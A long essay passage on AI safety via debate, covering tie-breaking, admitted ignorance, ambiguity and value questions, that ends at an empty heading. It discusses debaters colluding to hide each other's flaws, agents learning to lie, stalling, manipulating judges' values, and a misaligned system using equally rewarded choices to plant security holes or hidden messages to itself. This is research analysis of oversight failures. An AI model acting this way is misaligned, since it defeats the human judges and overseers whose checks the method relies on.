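Graded scores also make close calls matter less. If a judge always likes Alaska slightly more than Bali, Alaska wins every debate under the win-or-lose rule, for a payoff of 1. With graded scores, the same judge might give Alaska a payoff of only 0.05. A debater who says Bali then loses very little, so training pushes less hard towards Alaska, though Alaska is still the only equilibrium answer. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

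Rewarding both debaters when both answers seem good could encourage collusion, though it may seem fairer. Kovařík and Carey point out that each debater could benefit by keeping quiet about flaws in the other's answer. In the vacation debate, Alice would not mention the passport and Bob would not mention the Alaskan winter, so the asker would hear neither warning. Irving and colleagues reject a similar proposal, to reward both debaters when both are honest, because the designer has no independent definition of honesty to apply. The debaters could agree on statements that sound consistent but are all false.

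Penalising both debaters when the result is unclear causes a related problem. In Kovařík's example, a debater has noticed a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

Suppose the debaters start with even chances, and pointing out the fatal flaw gives the debater a 10% chance of confusing the judge and a 55% chance of winning otherwise. The debater then wins 49.5% of the time and loses 40.5%. If confusion counts as a draw, speaking up is clearly worthwhile. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater does better to leave the flaw unmentioned, because speaking up lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%. A rule meant to discourage confusing debates would then discourage a true and important objection.

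With more than two debaters, how ties break can determine whether anyone tells the truth. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a group of AI agents who answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human accepts the answer and rewards one agent at random. Otherwise, each agent presents evidence for its own answer, and the human chooses the answer with the most support and rewards one of its backers at random. Suppose there are two possible answers, the evidence is very slightly stronger for the true one, and the agents very slightly prefer the human to be wrong.

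If two agents disagree, each side has one backer, so the truthful side wins on its slightly stronger evidence. Both agents therefore tell the truth. With three agents, the side with two backers wins, because the difference in evidence is too small to outweigh an extra agent. If the first two disagree, the third decides the result. It expects the same share of the reward either way, so its slight preference for misleading the human leads it to lie. The other two foresee this, so they lie as well.

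Sornwanee proves that the pattern holds for any number of agents, within some limits on how strong the preferences and the difference in evidence can be. The pattern reverses if the agents slightly want the human to be right but the truth is slightly harder to support. An odd number of agents then tells the truth and an even number lies. The model is crude, since its human adds up evidence without considering why the agents chose it. Still, a designer might well add a third debater to avoid split decisions, and in this model that can make all three agents lie when two would have told the truth.

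### Ties caused by a short debate

Debaters can also face a tie between answers when only one of them is true. Kovařík and Carey prove this for debates like their bit-counting game, in which each debater can reveal only a limited number of facts. As before, a debater's score is the distance of its opponent's answer from the judge's final belief, minus the distance of its own. The debater with the higher answer reveals facts that raise the judge's belief, and the other reveals facts that lower it.

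The debater who speaks last has an advantage, because the opponent cannot reply. Suppose that with best play the belief ends at 0.3 if the debater pushing it down speaks last, and at 0.6 if the debater pushing it up speaks last. By Lemma 8 of the paper, every answer from 0.3 to 0.6 is then optimal when the speaking order is random. If the truth is 0.5, both debaters may answer 0.3, which is an error of 0.2.

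It helps to check a few payoffs.

- Alice says 0.3 and Bob says 0.6. If Bob speaks last, the belief ends at 0.6 and he gains 0.3. If Alice speaks last, it ends at 0.3 and she gains 0.3. On average, each gets nothing.
- Alice moves to the true answer, 0.5. If Bob speaks last, he now gains only 0.1, but if Alice speaks last, she gains only 0.1 too. Her average is still zero, so the truth has earned her nothing.
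- Alice says 0.8 and Bob says 0.5. She loses 0.1 if she speaks last and 0.3 if he does, an average loss of 0.2, which is her distance from the interval.

In general, a debater's average payoff is the opponent's distance from the interval minus its own. (The published proof gives half this amount, a slip that doesn't affect the lemma.) Answers outside the interval therefore lower a debater's average payoff, while all answers inside it do equally well, just as the holiday debate ruled out the motorway hotel but left Alaska and Bali tied. The tie inside the interval, though, is a fault of the debate, because a longer one might narrow the interval to 0.5, whereas no amount of further evidence would separate two equally good holidays.

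Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order to detect the problem. When both answers lie in the interval, the last speaker gains exactly the difference between them, so a large effect of order suggests that the debate is probably far from reliable. The test fails when both debaters give the same wrong answer. If both answer 0.3, for example, the difference is zero and reversing the order changes nothing. A designer would have to make them defend different answers during the test.

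This problem doesn't arise when each fact is independent evidence, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. The judge can in effect add the facts up, and their order doesn't change the sum. Kovařík and Carey show that the interval then shrinks to a single point and the debaters have only one optimal answer. That answer can still be wrong if the debate ends before the debaters have raised everything relevant.

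### Who picks among tied answers

When several answers tie, the rewards don't favor any of them, so a debater can choose among them for its own purposes without losing reward. A system could recommend Bali to everyone who books through a particular travel agency and Alaska to everyone else. If the two places tie for every asker, this is still an equilibrium, and no single recommendation is bad.

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) addresses this problem and extends the kind of argument made in UK AISI's safety case, which applies to settings where no single failure is a catastrophe. Pfau and Irving point out that small choices can still add up if a system coordinates them across many tasks. They call the details that the reward leaves open "free parameters". For example, a program that passes every test can be written in many ways, and a misaligned system might choose versions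 that make a later attack easier or use the choices to leave itself hidden messages. Picking one of sixteen equally good names for a variable carries four bits of information, so a hundred such names carry 400 bits.

When two holidays tie, someone other than the debaters can toss a coin to choose between them. This requires a list of the tied answers, and nobody can list all the equally good versions of a program several hundred lines long. Another approach is to reward the system for being unpredictable. Pfau and Irving expect the ideal version to be intractable in most cases, and an imperfect version may fail because a system can look very unpredictable by varying harmless names in its code while always leaving the same security hole.

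They propose a game instead.

1. Bob chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil" and does not show it to Alice.
2. Alice produces an output for the task.
3. If Bob's test does not flag the output, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that earns a similar reward and passes his test.

Nobody has to know in advance what a misaligned system would want. Bob tries to guess the pattern in Alice's choices, so her best defence is to choose without a pattern. Pfau and Irving argue that if computing power is unlimited and every output either succeeds or fails, the game has only one equilibrium, in which Bob's test flags a single randomly chosen output and Alice is equally likely to choose any of the successful ones.

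Spreading the choices evenly is safe only if enough of the successful outputs are harmless. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad output there is a good one with similar visible reward, such as the same program with the security hole removed. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs will be good. That conclusion seems to need the slightly stronger assumption that each bad output has its own good neighbour. If ten bad programs shared one good neighbour, choosing evenly among the eleven would produce a bad program ten times out of eleven.

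If computing power is limited, Bob could choose his tests from a small set, such as those that a short written prompt can define. Trivial differences, such as variable names, might then not affect the game, and training might be faster. Pfau and Irving say they don't know whether the game works well under such limits. They also note that Alice and Bob might collude if they share a misaligned goal.

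A commenter on the post thought the proposal was heading in the wrong direction because tests that let Bob detect harm can be reversed to flag harmless outputs. Alice would then have to be harmful about half the time to avoid being predictable, even if she would otherwise have been harmless. A respondent answered that most of Bob's tests would have nothing to do with safety, and that harmful aims are hard to pursue together without a visible loss of reward. The respondent also distinguished the modest goal of preventing Alice from serving one hidden aim across many tasks from the much stronger goal of making harmful outputs rare, and conceded that the stronger goal needs an assumption that probably fails for security holes in code.

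The commenter preferred to keep the system close to what a careful human would write, by giving it less reward for unusual choices. Its choices among equally good answers would then follow human habits, which people have some reason to trust, instead of being spread evenly. But this approach requires a supply of human work and may hold back a system that is more capable than its supervisors. One test proposed in the discussion is to train a model to write code with security holes, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of holes returns to normal. The post gives no results from such a test.

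## Arguing that a question has no single answer

A debater does not have to pick one of the obvious answers. When Bob says "Bali", Alice can answer "nobody can say", "it depends" or "both are right", and defend that. These replies seem similar, but they are true in different circumstances, and the asker should act differently after each.

"Nobody can say" fits a question whose answer nobody can work out. If the traveller wants whichever place will be sunnier in a particular week next year, no forecast reaches that far, but they can delay booking. "It depends" fits a question that leaves something out, such as whether the traveller wants to swim or to see glaciers, and the traveller can supply the missing preference. "Both are right" fits a traveller who has left nothing out but would be equally happy in either place, perhaps because all they want is a week without email. That traveller can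 choose by tossing a coin.

Bob also has to refute each reply in a different way. He can refute "nobody can say" with evidence that settles the matter. He can refute "it depends" by showing that the traveller has already mentioned swimming, or that Bali suits both swimmers and glacier-watchers. To refute "both are right", he needs something the traveller cares about that makes Bali better. Borderline cases are harder to match to one of these replies. An epistemicist would say that nobody can say whether Armstrong's animal is a cat, while a supervaluationist would say that it depends on how one makes the word "cat" precise.

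### Rewarding admitted ignorance

Irving and colleagues call replies of this kind "admitting ignorance". They expect some questions to be too hard for debate, either because the debaters don't know the answer or because arguing for it would take too long. If judges rewarded only definite answers, debaters would give definite answers to these questions too, and nobody could tell those answers from well-founded ones. They therefore recommend that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise debaters could safely reply "nobody can say" to every question.

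Sometimes the debaters know the answer but cannot show it. The paper's example is a coin flip that the judge never sees. Both debaters may have watched the coin land heads, but no argument they make can help the judge work out how it landed. The claim that nobody can say is then false, because the debaters know the answer, even though the judge has no way to tell.

The paper describes a way to test the claim that a question would take too long to settle. Suppose the question is who wins a board game from a given position, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice claims that the game can't be resolved in that time. The two then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that a short debate can settle the question. If Alice holds out, she has shown that it can't, provided that Bob played as well as anyone could.

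Outside board games, the same test would reward stalling. A debater who kept asking what the opponent's words meant, as one player did in the OpenAI physics debates, could also last 100 turns. Kovařík and Carey say that even their very simple model of debate gives debaters an incentive to stall to avoid losing. They also mention a judge who may ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate, but that would help a debater who is about to lose. So the judge has to check that Alice survived by answering Bob's points.

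### When a missing move matters

Almost any game has some very long lines of play. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷. So Alice has to show that a long line affects the result, not just that one exists. Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pair of small game trees. The pair below works the same way but uses made-up numbers.

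Max wants a high score and Min wants a low one. Max moves first, and the debate allows only two moves. The question is whether the score under best play, *V*, is at most 4.

- **The long line does not matter.** If Max goes left, Min can end the game at 4 or 7. If Max goes right, Min can end it at 2 or continue to a position where Max would choose between 3 and 5. Whichever way Max goes, Min can finish at 4 or 2 within two moves, which proves that *V* is at most 4. If Max pleads ignorance, Max should lose.
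- **The long line matters.** The tree is the same except that the 2 is now a 10. If Max goes right, Min can end the game at 10, which is worse for Min, or continue to the position that needs a third move. Min continues, and the debate stops with no score. Min has no way to prove in two moves that *V* is at most 4, and Max has shown this by going right.

In the second tree, *V* is exactly 5, because Max would choose 5 at the third move. The claim that *V* is at most 4 is false, and a debate one move longer would show that it is false. Justified ignorance here is therefore relative to a limit on the debate's length. A judge who concluded that the question had no answer would have misunderstood what Max proved.

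### The vacation test

The paper's other example of admitted ignorance is the choice between Alaska and Bali. Alice argues that nobody can answer with confidence because the two places are too dissimilar to compare. Ignorance is perhaps the wrong word, since that could be true even if the traveller knew every fact about both. According to Irving and colleagues, Bob can counter by pointing to an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska contradicts.

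For example, Bob says that Bali is warmer, and Alice replies that Alaska has glaciers. If the judge cannot say whether warmth or glaciers should count for more, Alice has cancelled Bob's point. Bob can make a stronger argument by pointing out that the traveller is recovering from an injury and has to swim in the sea every day. If the judge thinks that no glacier could make up for missing the swimming, Alice cannot cancel this point, and Bob has shown that the question has an answer.

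This approach works well when one consideration is decisive, but less well when many small ones add up. Suppose Bali is a little warmer, cheaper, quieter and easier to reach. Alice can use the glaciers against whichever advantage Bob picks, even if all four together clearly outweigh the glaciers. Bob could present all four as a single advantage, but the judge then has more to check, and Alice can attack the weakest. The paper notes a similar difficulty with arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, and suggests that debaters state their confidence in each piece. Bob could state how much each advantage is worth, though a traveller who can't weigh warmth against glaciers may not be able to check his figures.

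### Too much ignorance or too little

Judges can be too willing to accept admissions of ignorance. Irving and colleagues point out that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that we can never know anything for certain. A small difference in how persuasive the judge finds doubt could change what the debaters learn. Suppose that "nobody can say" beats a wrong answer easily and beats the correct answer 55% of the time. Both debaters will then learn to say it every time. If the figure is 45%, they will learn never to say it. If the judge is just as hard to convince that nobody can say when the question really is too difficult, the debaters will give confident answers there too.

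A designer can detect only one of these failures by watching the debates. If 900 debates out of 1,000 end in "nobody can say", the system is clearly not much use. But suppose Alice gives a confident answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob points this out and loses. The transcript looks like one in which Alice was right to be confident. The paper says the designer may not know when this is happening, and so calls the failure only partly measurable.

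A designer could partly test for overconfidence by mixing in 100 questions that the debaters cannot possibly answer, such as how a coin will land tomorrow, and counting the confident answers. This gives an error rate for the planted questions, but debaters who learn to recognise questions about coins may remain overconfident about economics.

Kovařík, commenting online as VojtaKovarik, gives a reason to expect real questions of this kind under any rules. He thinks that for each judge there is a maximum distance between what the judge already understands and what a debater can get across, so a debater can't convince the judge of a true claim beyond it. It then matters whether an honest debater can convince the judge that a question is too difficult to explain, without the same argument also working on questions that can be explained.

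### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong thought that the proposal about admitted ignorance only moved the problem to whether the question is ambiguous. If Alice expects Bali to sound more attractive than Alaska, she can argue that the question is ambiguous, and will whenever she expects to win that way. Bob will argue that it is clear. Armstrong calls this contest the Ministry of Ambiguity versus the Department of Clarity. Both debaters are still trying to persuade the judge by whatever means work, and someone who can persuade a judge to choose a holiday can probably also persuade them that the question is ambiguous.

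When one debater argues that a question has a single answer and the other argues that it is ambiguous, both will nearly always have something to say, because most questions are somewhat ambiguous and few are completely so. Suppose the question is "At what temperature does water boil?" One debater answers 100°C. The other says it depends on the air pressure, and that water boils at about 88°C in La Paz. The first debater should win if the question comes from a child's homework, but the second should win if someone in La Paz is asking why their potatoes are still hard. Whether a question is ambiguous also has borderline cases, so the debaters can dispute the meaning of "ambiguous" just as they disputed the meaning of "cat".

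The original rules offer a little protection, because a debater who switches answers midway ought to lose. Alice could not change her answer from Alaska to "it's ambiguous" when Bali pulls ahead. She would have to argue that the question is ambiguous from the start. But training can teach her which questions she tends to lose with a definite answer, and she can open by calling those ambiguous. Her choice then depends on her chances of winning and only indirectly on the question itself.

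Irving and Christiano do not seem to have answered Armstrong directly. The closest they come is in later work with Barnes and colleagues, where the judge decides which answer is better instead of which is true. Under that rule, "100°C at sea level, about 88°C in La Paz" can beat "100°C" without anyone deciding whether the question was ambiguous. The rule helps less with the holiday question, because a judge who wants a recommendation may think "Bali" is better than "it depends".

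UK AISI's safety case assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. Armstrong's objection is in effect that this assumption fails for ambiguous questions. A developer could respond by keeping such questions away from the judges, but would first need a way to recognise them.

### Predicting what would persuade the asker

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested another answer for Alice: "You could be convinced that either Alaska or Bali is a good vacation destination." This answer has the advantage of making a claim about the asker that could turn out false. But as worded, the claim is too weak, since anyone can believe that two places are both good. Alice needs to claim that the asker could be convinced that Alaska is better, and could equally be convinced that Bali is.

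The commenter doubted that even a true claim of this kind would win, because the judge has to hear one case before the other and the first might settle the matter. A traveller who has just heard about untamed wilderness and booked a flight to Anchorage may sincerely deny that anyone could have talked them into Bali. Alice would then lose because whichever case came first would persuade the traveller, which is what made her claim true.

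The proposed remedy was to use separate trees of argument, as in factored evaluation, which splits the judging of an answer into smaller questions for people who each see only their own part. One person would see only the best case for Alaska, and another only the best case for Bali. If each found their case convincing, that would support Alice. But with only two people, the result might mean that one has always liked snow and the other beaches.

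Larger groups would help. Suppose researchers divide 100 travellers at random, and 40 of the 50 who hear the Alaska case choose Alaska, while 42 of the 50 who hear the Bali case choose Bali. If these rates hold for travellers in general, 80% would choose Alaska after one case and 84% would choose Bali after the other. Those percentages add up to 164%, so at least 64% of travellers must belong to both groups and would go wherever the case they heard recommended. (With samples this small, the true figure could be a good deal lower.)

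A reply to the commenter proposed a third AI system to predict the outcome.

1. Before the debate, the system gives the probability that the judge will choose each side, depending on which case comes first.
2. Someone other than the judge keeps these figures hidden, so that they cannot influence the result.
3. The debate runs in one order, and someone records the verdict.
4. After many debates, researchers check the predictions.

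The system would need good calibration, meaning events to which it assigns a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. It would also need good discrimination, meaning it assigns different probabilities to people who will choose differently. A system that gave 55% for every traveller could be perfectly calibrated if 55% of them chose Alaska, but it would not help predict which travellers would do so.

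Suppose a system with a good record predicts that a traveller will choose Alaska with 90% probability if they hear the case for Alaska first, but with 20% probability if they hear the case for Bali first. The traveller's choice is then a very poor guide to which holiday is better. If the figures are 88% and 85%, the order hardly affects the choice. Researchers can't test both predictions on one person, because hearing the cases in one order spoils the test of the other order, but they can toss a coin to set the order for each person and check each prediction across many people.

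Both proposals have a weakness on questions of fact. An owner who knows nothing about poisons may believe whichever speaker goes first about whether permethrin is safe for Armstrong's animal. If separate groups of such owners each heard only one side, each group might be convinced, and a well-calibrated system would predict this correctly. But the product may still kill the animal. Ignorance can make people persuadable in either direction as easily as ambiguity in the question can.

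The predictions could still serve as a warning not to rely on a verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest that if people judge some questions better than others, it may be enough to know which questions they cannot judge with confidence. A large gap between the two predictions would identify many of those questions. However, a record built on today's debaters might not hold for more persuasive debaters.

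### A theory that makes the question definite

VojtaKovarik also replied to Armstrong. His intuition was that the holiday question does have too many right answers, but he could imagine an "objective fun theory" that would make it well posed. In a debate, Alice would say that no such theory could exist, and Bob would explain its central idea and eventually win. Kovařík compared this to explaining integration to someone who thinks there is no principled way to measure the area of a circle.

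The comparison shows what Bob would have to do. A square that just fits inside a circle of radius 1 has an area of 2, and one that just fits around it has an area of 4. For regular polygons with 96 sides, the areas are about 3.139 and 3.143, and as the number of sides grows, both areas approach the same number. The doubter already accepts that a shape inside another has the smaller area, so cannot reasonably reject the result. Other sound methods of measuring the circle give the same number.

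A theory of fun would probably be less successful. Suppose Bob proposes rating each day of the holiday out of 10 and adding up the ratings. Bali has seven days at 7, a total of 49. Alaska has six days at 5 and one at 10, a total of 40. Alice can reply that people go on holiday for the best day, which makes Alaska the winner by 10 to 7. Unless Bob can show that the traveller is already committed to adding up the ratings, his method is one acceptable standard among several.

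Kovařík thinks his reply only weakens the objection, because it shows that fewer questions are underdefined than people think but doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the judge. He also thinks it seems "extremely dangerous" to routinely hold debates in which an AI explains to people how to think about something. A successful explanation would change how the judge assesses later arguments, including those about other questions. The circle argument is safer than most because anyone who doubts it can check each step with a ruler.

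### Checking a claim of ambiguity

The judge's task would be easier if Alice had to show the ambiguity by writing out in full two readings of the question that the asker could have meant, and then showing that they have different answers. Bob could then argue that the asker could not have meant one of the readings, or dispute one of the answers. The judge would rule only on the point Bob chose.

"Is this animal a cat?" passes the check, with one reading about genes and another about looks and behaviour. "How many primes are there between 5 and 10?" also passes, because the answer depends on whether "between" includes 5. "How many primes are there between 20 and 30?" contains the same unclear word but fails, because neither 20 nor 30 is prime, so the answer is two on both readings. "Name a prime between 20 and 30" has two correct answers on a single reading, so Alice should say "both are right"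 and would deserve to lose if she said "it depends".

Alice supplies the pair of readings with their answers as evidence, and the judge only has to check it, as with a problem in NP. She cannot support "nobody can say" with a single piece of evidence like this, because it is a claim about every argument Bob might make. Bob cannot show that a question is clear in the same way either, since he would have to rule out every possible pair. It therefore seems right to put the burden of proof on Alice and treat a question as clear until she produces a pair that holds up.

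The weak point is the word "acceptable", because with enough ingenuity Alice can find a second reading of almost any question. Asked whether Paris is in France, she can mention the one in Texas. A persuasive debater might make a strained reading seem natural, which is a narrower version of Armstrong's worry. One safeguard would be to show the question, its context and both readings to people who have not seen the debate, and ask them whether the asker could have meant each one. They would surely reject the Texas reading if the asker was planning a trip to the Louvre. If the asker is still available, they can also say which reading they meant. An asker who says "I meant the genes" gives the question about the animal a definite answer.

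For the holiday, Alice could offer the questions "Where would I rest best?" (Bali) and "Where would I see something I could not see at home?" (Alaska). Bob might reply that Bali has temples the traveller could not see at home either. Bali would then answer both questions, so they would no longer show that the choice has no single answer, and neither debater would have to persuade the traveller that they had always been an explorer.

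## Value questions and the need to choose an action

A traveller who can say whether they want rest or novelty has made the holiday question definite. Some people can't do this because they are still trying to decide what to want. Suppose a health board can afford one of two programmes. Programme A would save 100 people, who would each live another 15 years, and Programme B would save 60 people, who would each live another 60 years. The budget lapses at the end of the month, and if the board funds neither programme, all 160 people will die.

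The terms are clear. A programme saves someone if they would die this year without it and survive with it, and years are easy to count. Debate suits disputes about such figures. If Alice, who argues for A, relies on a trial that left out the patients who stopped taking the drug, Bob can point this out and the judge can check. This might even end the argument, because if the corrected figure for A were 40 people, B would save more lives and more years of life, and nobody would have to weigh lives against years.

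If the original figures stand, though, A saves more lives, 100 to 60, and B adds more life-years, 3,600 to 1,500. The board can get correct answers to both questions, which programme saves more lives and which adds more life-years, and still not know which one to fund.

Suppose the board gives each person saved a credit of *k* years, whatever their age, and adds the years they go on to live. A scores 100 × (*k* + 15) and B scores 60 × (*k* + 60), so the two are equal when *k* is 52.5, and A scores higher when *k* is above that. A board that cares only about years sets *k* at 0, and one that cares almost entirely about the number of lives saved sets it very high. Alice and Bob could agree on every fact about the programmes and still disagree about *k*, and no trial would show which of them was right.

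The disagreement can also be hidden in a choice that looks technical, such as the discount rate. Health economists often discount future years, counting each one for slightly less than the year before. With *k* at 0 and a discount rate of 3% a year, B leads by about 1,661 to 1,194. At 6%, A leads by 971 to 970. Alice could therefore win a debate about life-years by arguing for a higher discount rate. The choice of rate is partly a question of economics, but it also depends on how much a year of life in 2070 matters, and a judge might miss that.

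### Neither better nor equal

A board member who has thought hard about the programmes may conclude that neither is better. This sounds like a tie, but a small improvement to either side would break an exact tie. If two piles of coins are worth the same, adding a penny to one makes it worth more than the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* builds what she calls the small-improvement argument on this point. Applied here, the argument compares the other programme with A+, a version of A that saves 101 people.

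1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

The argument equivocates unless "better" means the same thing throughout. If it does, the argument depends mostly on step 3. Someone with an exact value of *k* could not accept both step 1 and step 3, because step 1 would require *k* to be 52.5, and at that value the extra person adds 67.5 years to A's score and breaks the tie.

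But few people have an exact value for *k*. Suppose the board thinks any *k* from 40 to 70 is reasonable. A then beats B on every reasonable value only if it saves at least 110 people, and loses on every one only if it saves 91 or fewer. If A saves between 92 and 109 people, neither programme is better, and saving 101 instead of 100 does not change that.

A choice of dessert is Chang's best case against the reply that a single correct *k* exists in the range and the board is just unsure which it is. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. The diner finds the pie tastier with whipped cream, but still not tastier than the sorbet. Nobody knows better than the diner what tastes good to them, so it is hard to see what they could be ignorant of.

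A health board has no such authority over the value of other people's lives. Chang argues that practical certainty is enough to conclude that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but she accepts that it is harder to reach when more is at stake. So the reply from ignorance is probably stronger for the two programmes than for the desserts.

Chang thinks many such options are comparable, though philosophers often call them incomparable. She considers them "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. Two options are on a par when they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but differ greatly in kind. A programme that saved one person for 60 years would not be in A's neighbourhood, and A would clearly be better.

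That last comparison also begins another of her arguments. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but the argument also works with the two programmes. A is better than a programme that saves one person for 60 years, so the two are comparable. Adding one more person to that programme surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Adding people one at a time eventually turns it into B, so A and B are comparable.

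This closely resembles the argument that a dog is a cat, which moved from a cat to a dog one parent or child at a time. Chang recognises this and argues that her cases are not borderline. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that "is comparable with" is itself vague, and that Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. The objection seems serious, but it does not affect the small-improvement argument, because that argument shows only that the options are not equal.

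The accounts imply different actions for the board. If there is a right *k* that the board does not know, it should keep investigating for as long as it can. If there is no fact about which programme is better because "better" is vague, Chang thinks it is always rational to settle the matter arbitrarily. If the programmes are on a par, she thinks the chooser can commit to one of them. For example, a person who commits to a career in law for its financial security gives themselves a new reason to become a lawyer. She thinks it is also rational to drift into law without committing to anything. Her examples are mostly about people choosing for themselves, and it is much less clear whether a board can create reasons in this way when other people's lives are at stake.

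### What a forced verdict records

If a judge has to name a winner, the training data look the same whether the judge had a firm preference, guessed or thought the programmes were on a par. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises preference data in general on these grounds. It calls the current procedure flawed from the start because people who compare two outputs usually have to prefer one and can't answer "incomparable".

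*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that people's behaviour rarely shows whether they found two options incommensurable, found them equal or were unsure how they compared. Someone who struggles to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona and then picks Lisbon has not shown that they prefer it. The paper also says that enough good data could still, in principle, teach a system to respond to hard choices as people do.

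The small-improvement argument suggests a way to collect some of that data. Researchers could run the same debate with A saving 100 people, then 101, 105 and 110, using different judges each time. If the programmes were exactly equal, the verdicts should swing to A as soon as the number rises. If they barely move before 110, the judges probably found the choice hard. (They may also not have been paying attention to the numbers, so the series should include a version in which A saves 1,000.)

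Debate can still help when two options, A and B, are on a par, because it can eliminate worse versions of each. A debater who names A will lose to one who names A+, a better version of A, so both debaters have a reason to find the 101st person. That reason is weaker if the opponent always names B, because A and A+ do equally well against B.

A series of decisions is more dangerous. For a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, Irving and colleagues propose one debate per action. Suppose the board funds A+ in the first year. The next year a debate leads it to switch to B, which is acceptable because B is no worse than A+. A year later another debate leads it to switch to A, which is no worse than B. Each verdict is defensible, but the board now funds A, which saves 100 people a year, when A+ would save 101. To prevent this, the judge has to know which programmes the board has already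 funded and given up.

### Mistaken sentiments and judgement on reflection

The abstract of the 2018 paper offers debate as a way to evaluate "a question or proposed action", so Irving and colleagues meant it to help with choices like the board's. But they also write that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They worry in particular about whether debate can talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggest testing this on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and checking whether the bias shrinks as debates grow from one step to two or three.

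A bias of this kind could easily affect the board. Alice opens by saying that A saves 100 people, and the judge favours A. Bob replies that A also leaves 60 people to die, most of them young. If the judge's preference disappears once both programmes are described both ways, Bob's reply has removed a mistake. However, this test requires researchers to know in advance what the mistake is. They know that a verdict shouldn't depend on wording, but they don't know whether 40 or 70 is a mistaken value for *k*.

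The paper's method for combining several considerations has the same problem. One debater summarises how they add up, and the other challenges any part of the summary, until they are disputing a single item. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by something as simple as addition. The board's formula is little more than addition, but if Bob challenges *k*, the debate narrows to a number that the judge cannot check.

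For such questions, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treating as correct the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, could think for as long as they liked and had learned to avoid their own biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. The proposal does not depend on whether some actions are objectively good. If a board member's *k* would settle at 45 after unlimited reflection, then B is the right answer for that member, and an answer's distance from the truth is well defined again.

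The answer may not settle, though. Someone who first reflects on the idea that everyone's life counts the same might end up at 70, and someone who starts with how much a child stands to lose might end up at 40. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They write mainly about aligning a system with one person's values, because that is hard enough, and they expect disagreements between people and between cultures to remain after reflection.

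For questions on which people still disagree, they would have the system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or else do nothing and let people deliberate further. The first is sometimes possible. For example, if the board could also fund a programme C that saved 90 people for 45 years each, C would beat B on both counts and would beat A for any *k* below 255. Debaters who can choose their own answers have a strong reason to find C, because almost every judge would prefer it. This is an advantage of debate over asking people to choose between two fixed options.

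The board can choose only A or B, however, and doing nothing ranks last by both standards. Irving and Askell recognise that waiting is not always possible. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to steer left or right around an obstacle. But they believe inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety, since it leaves people where they would be without a powerful AI system. That is plausible for a proposal to rebuild the power grid, but much less so for a hospital or a relief agency.

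Irving and Askell also propose studying judges by experiment, with people as the two debaters and the judge. They hope to find or train "superjudges" who are unusually good at judging debates, much as some amateur forecasters predict world events better than many professionals. Such experiments need questions with known answers, which they admit are harder to find when the questions are more value-laden.

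A partial standard can help. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers, with names that sounded either white or African American, and the name significantly changed the reply rate. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should not have mattered. Researchers could similarly check whether a judge gives the board the same advice whichever debater speaks first. This would expose careless or prejudiced judges, but two careful judges, one with a *k* of 40 and the other with a *k* of 70, would both pass and still disagree.

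### Debaters who shape the preference

Reflection is a useful target only if the debate brings the judge closer to it. Armstrong's worry that the holiday debaters would shape the asker's preferences applies here too. Alice can convince the judge that they have always cared most about lives by talking about grandparents who hold families together, and Bob can convince them that they have always cared most about years of life by talking about children who have not yet started school.

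This is hard to distinguish from learning. A judge who had never thought about how long the survivors would live ought to change their mind when Bob mentions it. Moral arguments work partly by making people consider things they had neglected. A rule against changing the judge's values would therefore also prevent debate from correcting the mistaken sentiments that concerned Irving and colleagues.

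There is some evidence that language models' values shift when they debate each other. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), when models that started out disagreeing reached a consensus, the values they cited became 30% to 60% more similar on average. This suggests that agreement can come from one side adopting the other's values, and not only from new facts. The debates had no human judge, so they don't show that debaters would change a person's values.

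Chang's account of commitment makes Armstrong's problem worse. If Alice gets the judge to commit to counting every life equally, the judge may gain a new reason to fund A. Her answer would then become correct because she had argued for it, and a later check would find no error. If only freely made commitments counted, the board would need to tell them from commitments that a skilled debater had produced.

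In a discussion under *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík is more cautious and sorts questions by how far he trusts people to judge them. He thinks debate is safe for some questions and unsafe for others, and that nobody really knows which group the rest belong to. Mathematical proofs could go in the first group and hard philosophical questions in the second. He tentatively places "what is a reasonable way of curing cancer?" somewhere between the two. He also separates the chance of a bad answer from the harm it would do, and assumes throughout that the debaters can't take control of the judge's mind.

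Under this scheme, the number of people each programme saves is a safe question and *k* is an unsafe one. The discount rate causes trouble because it looks like a safe question but can reverse the result. The scheme protects the board only if someone notices this before the debate starts.

### Whether value judgements can be left out

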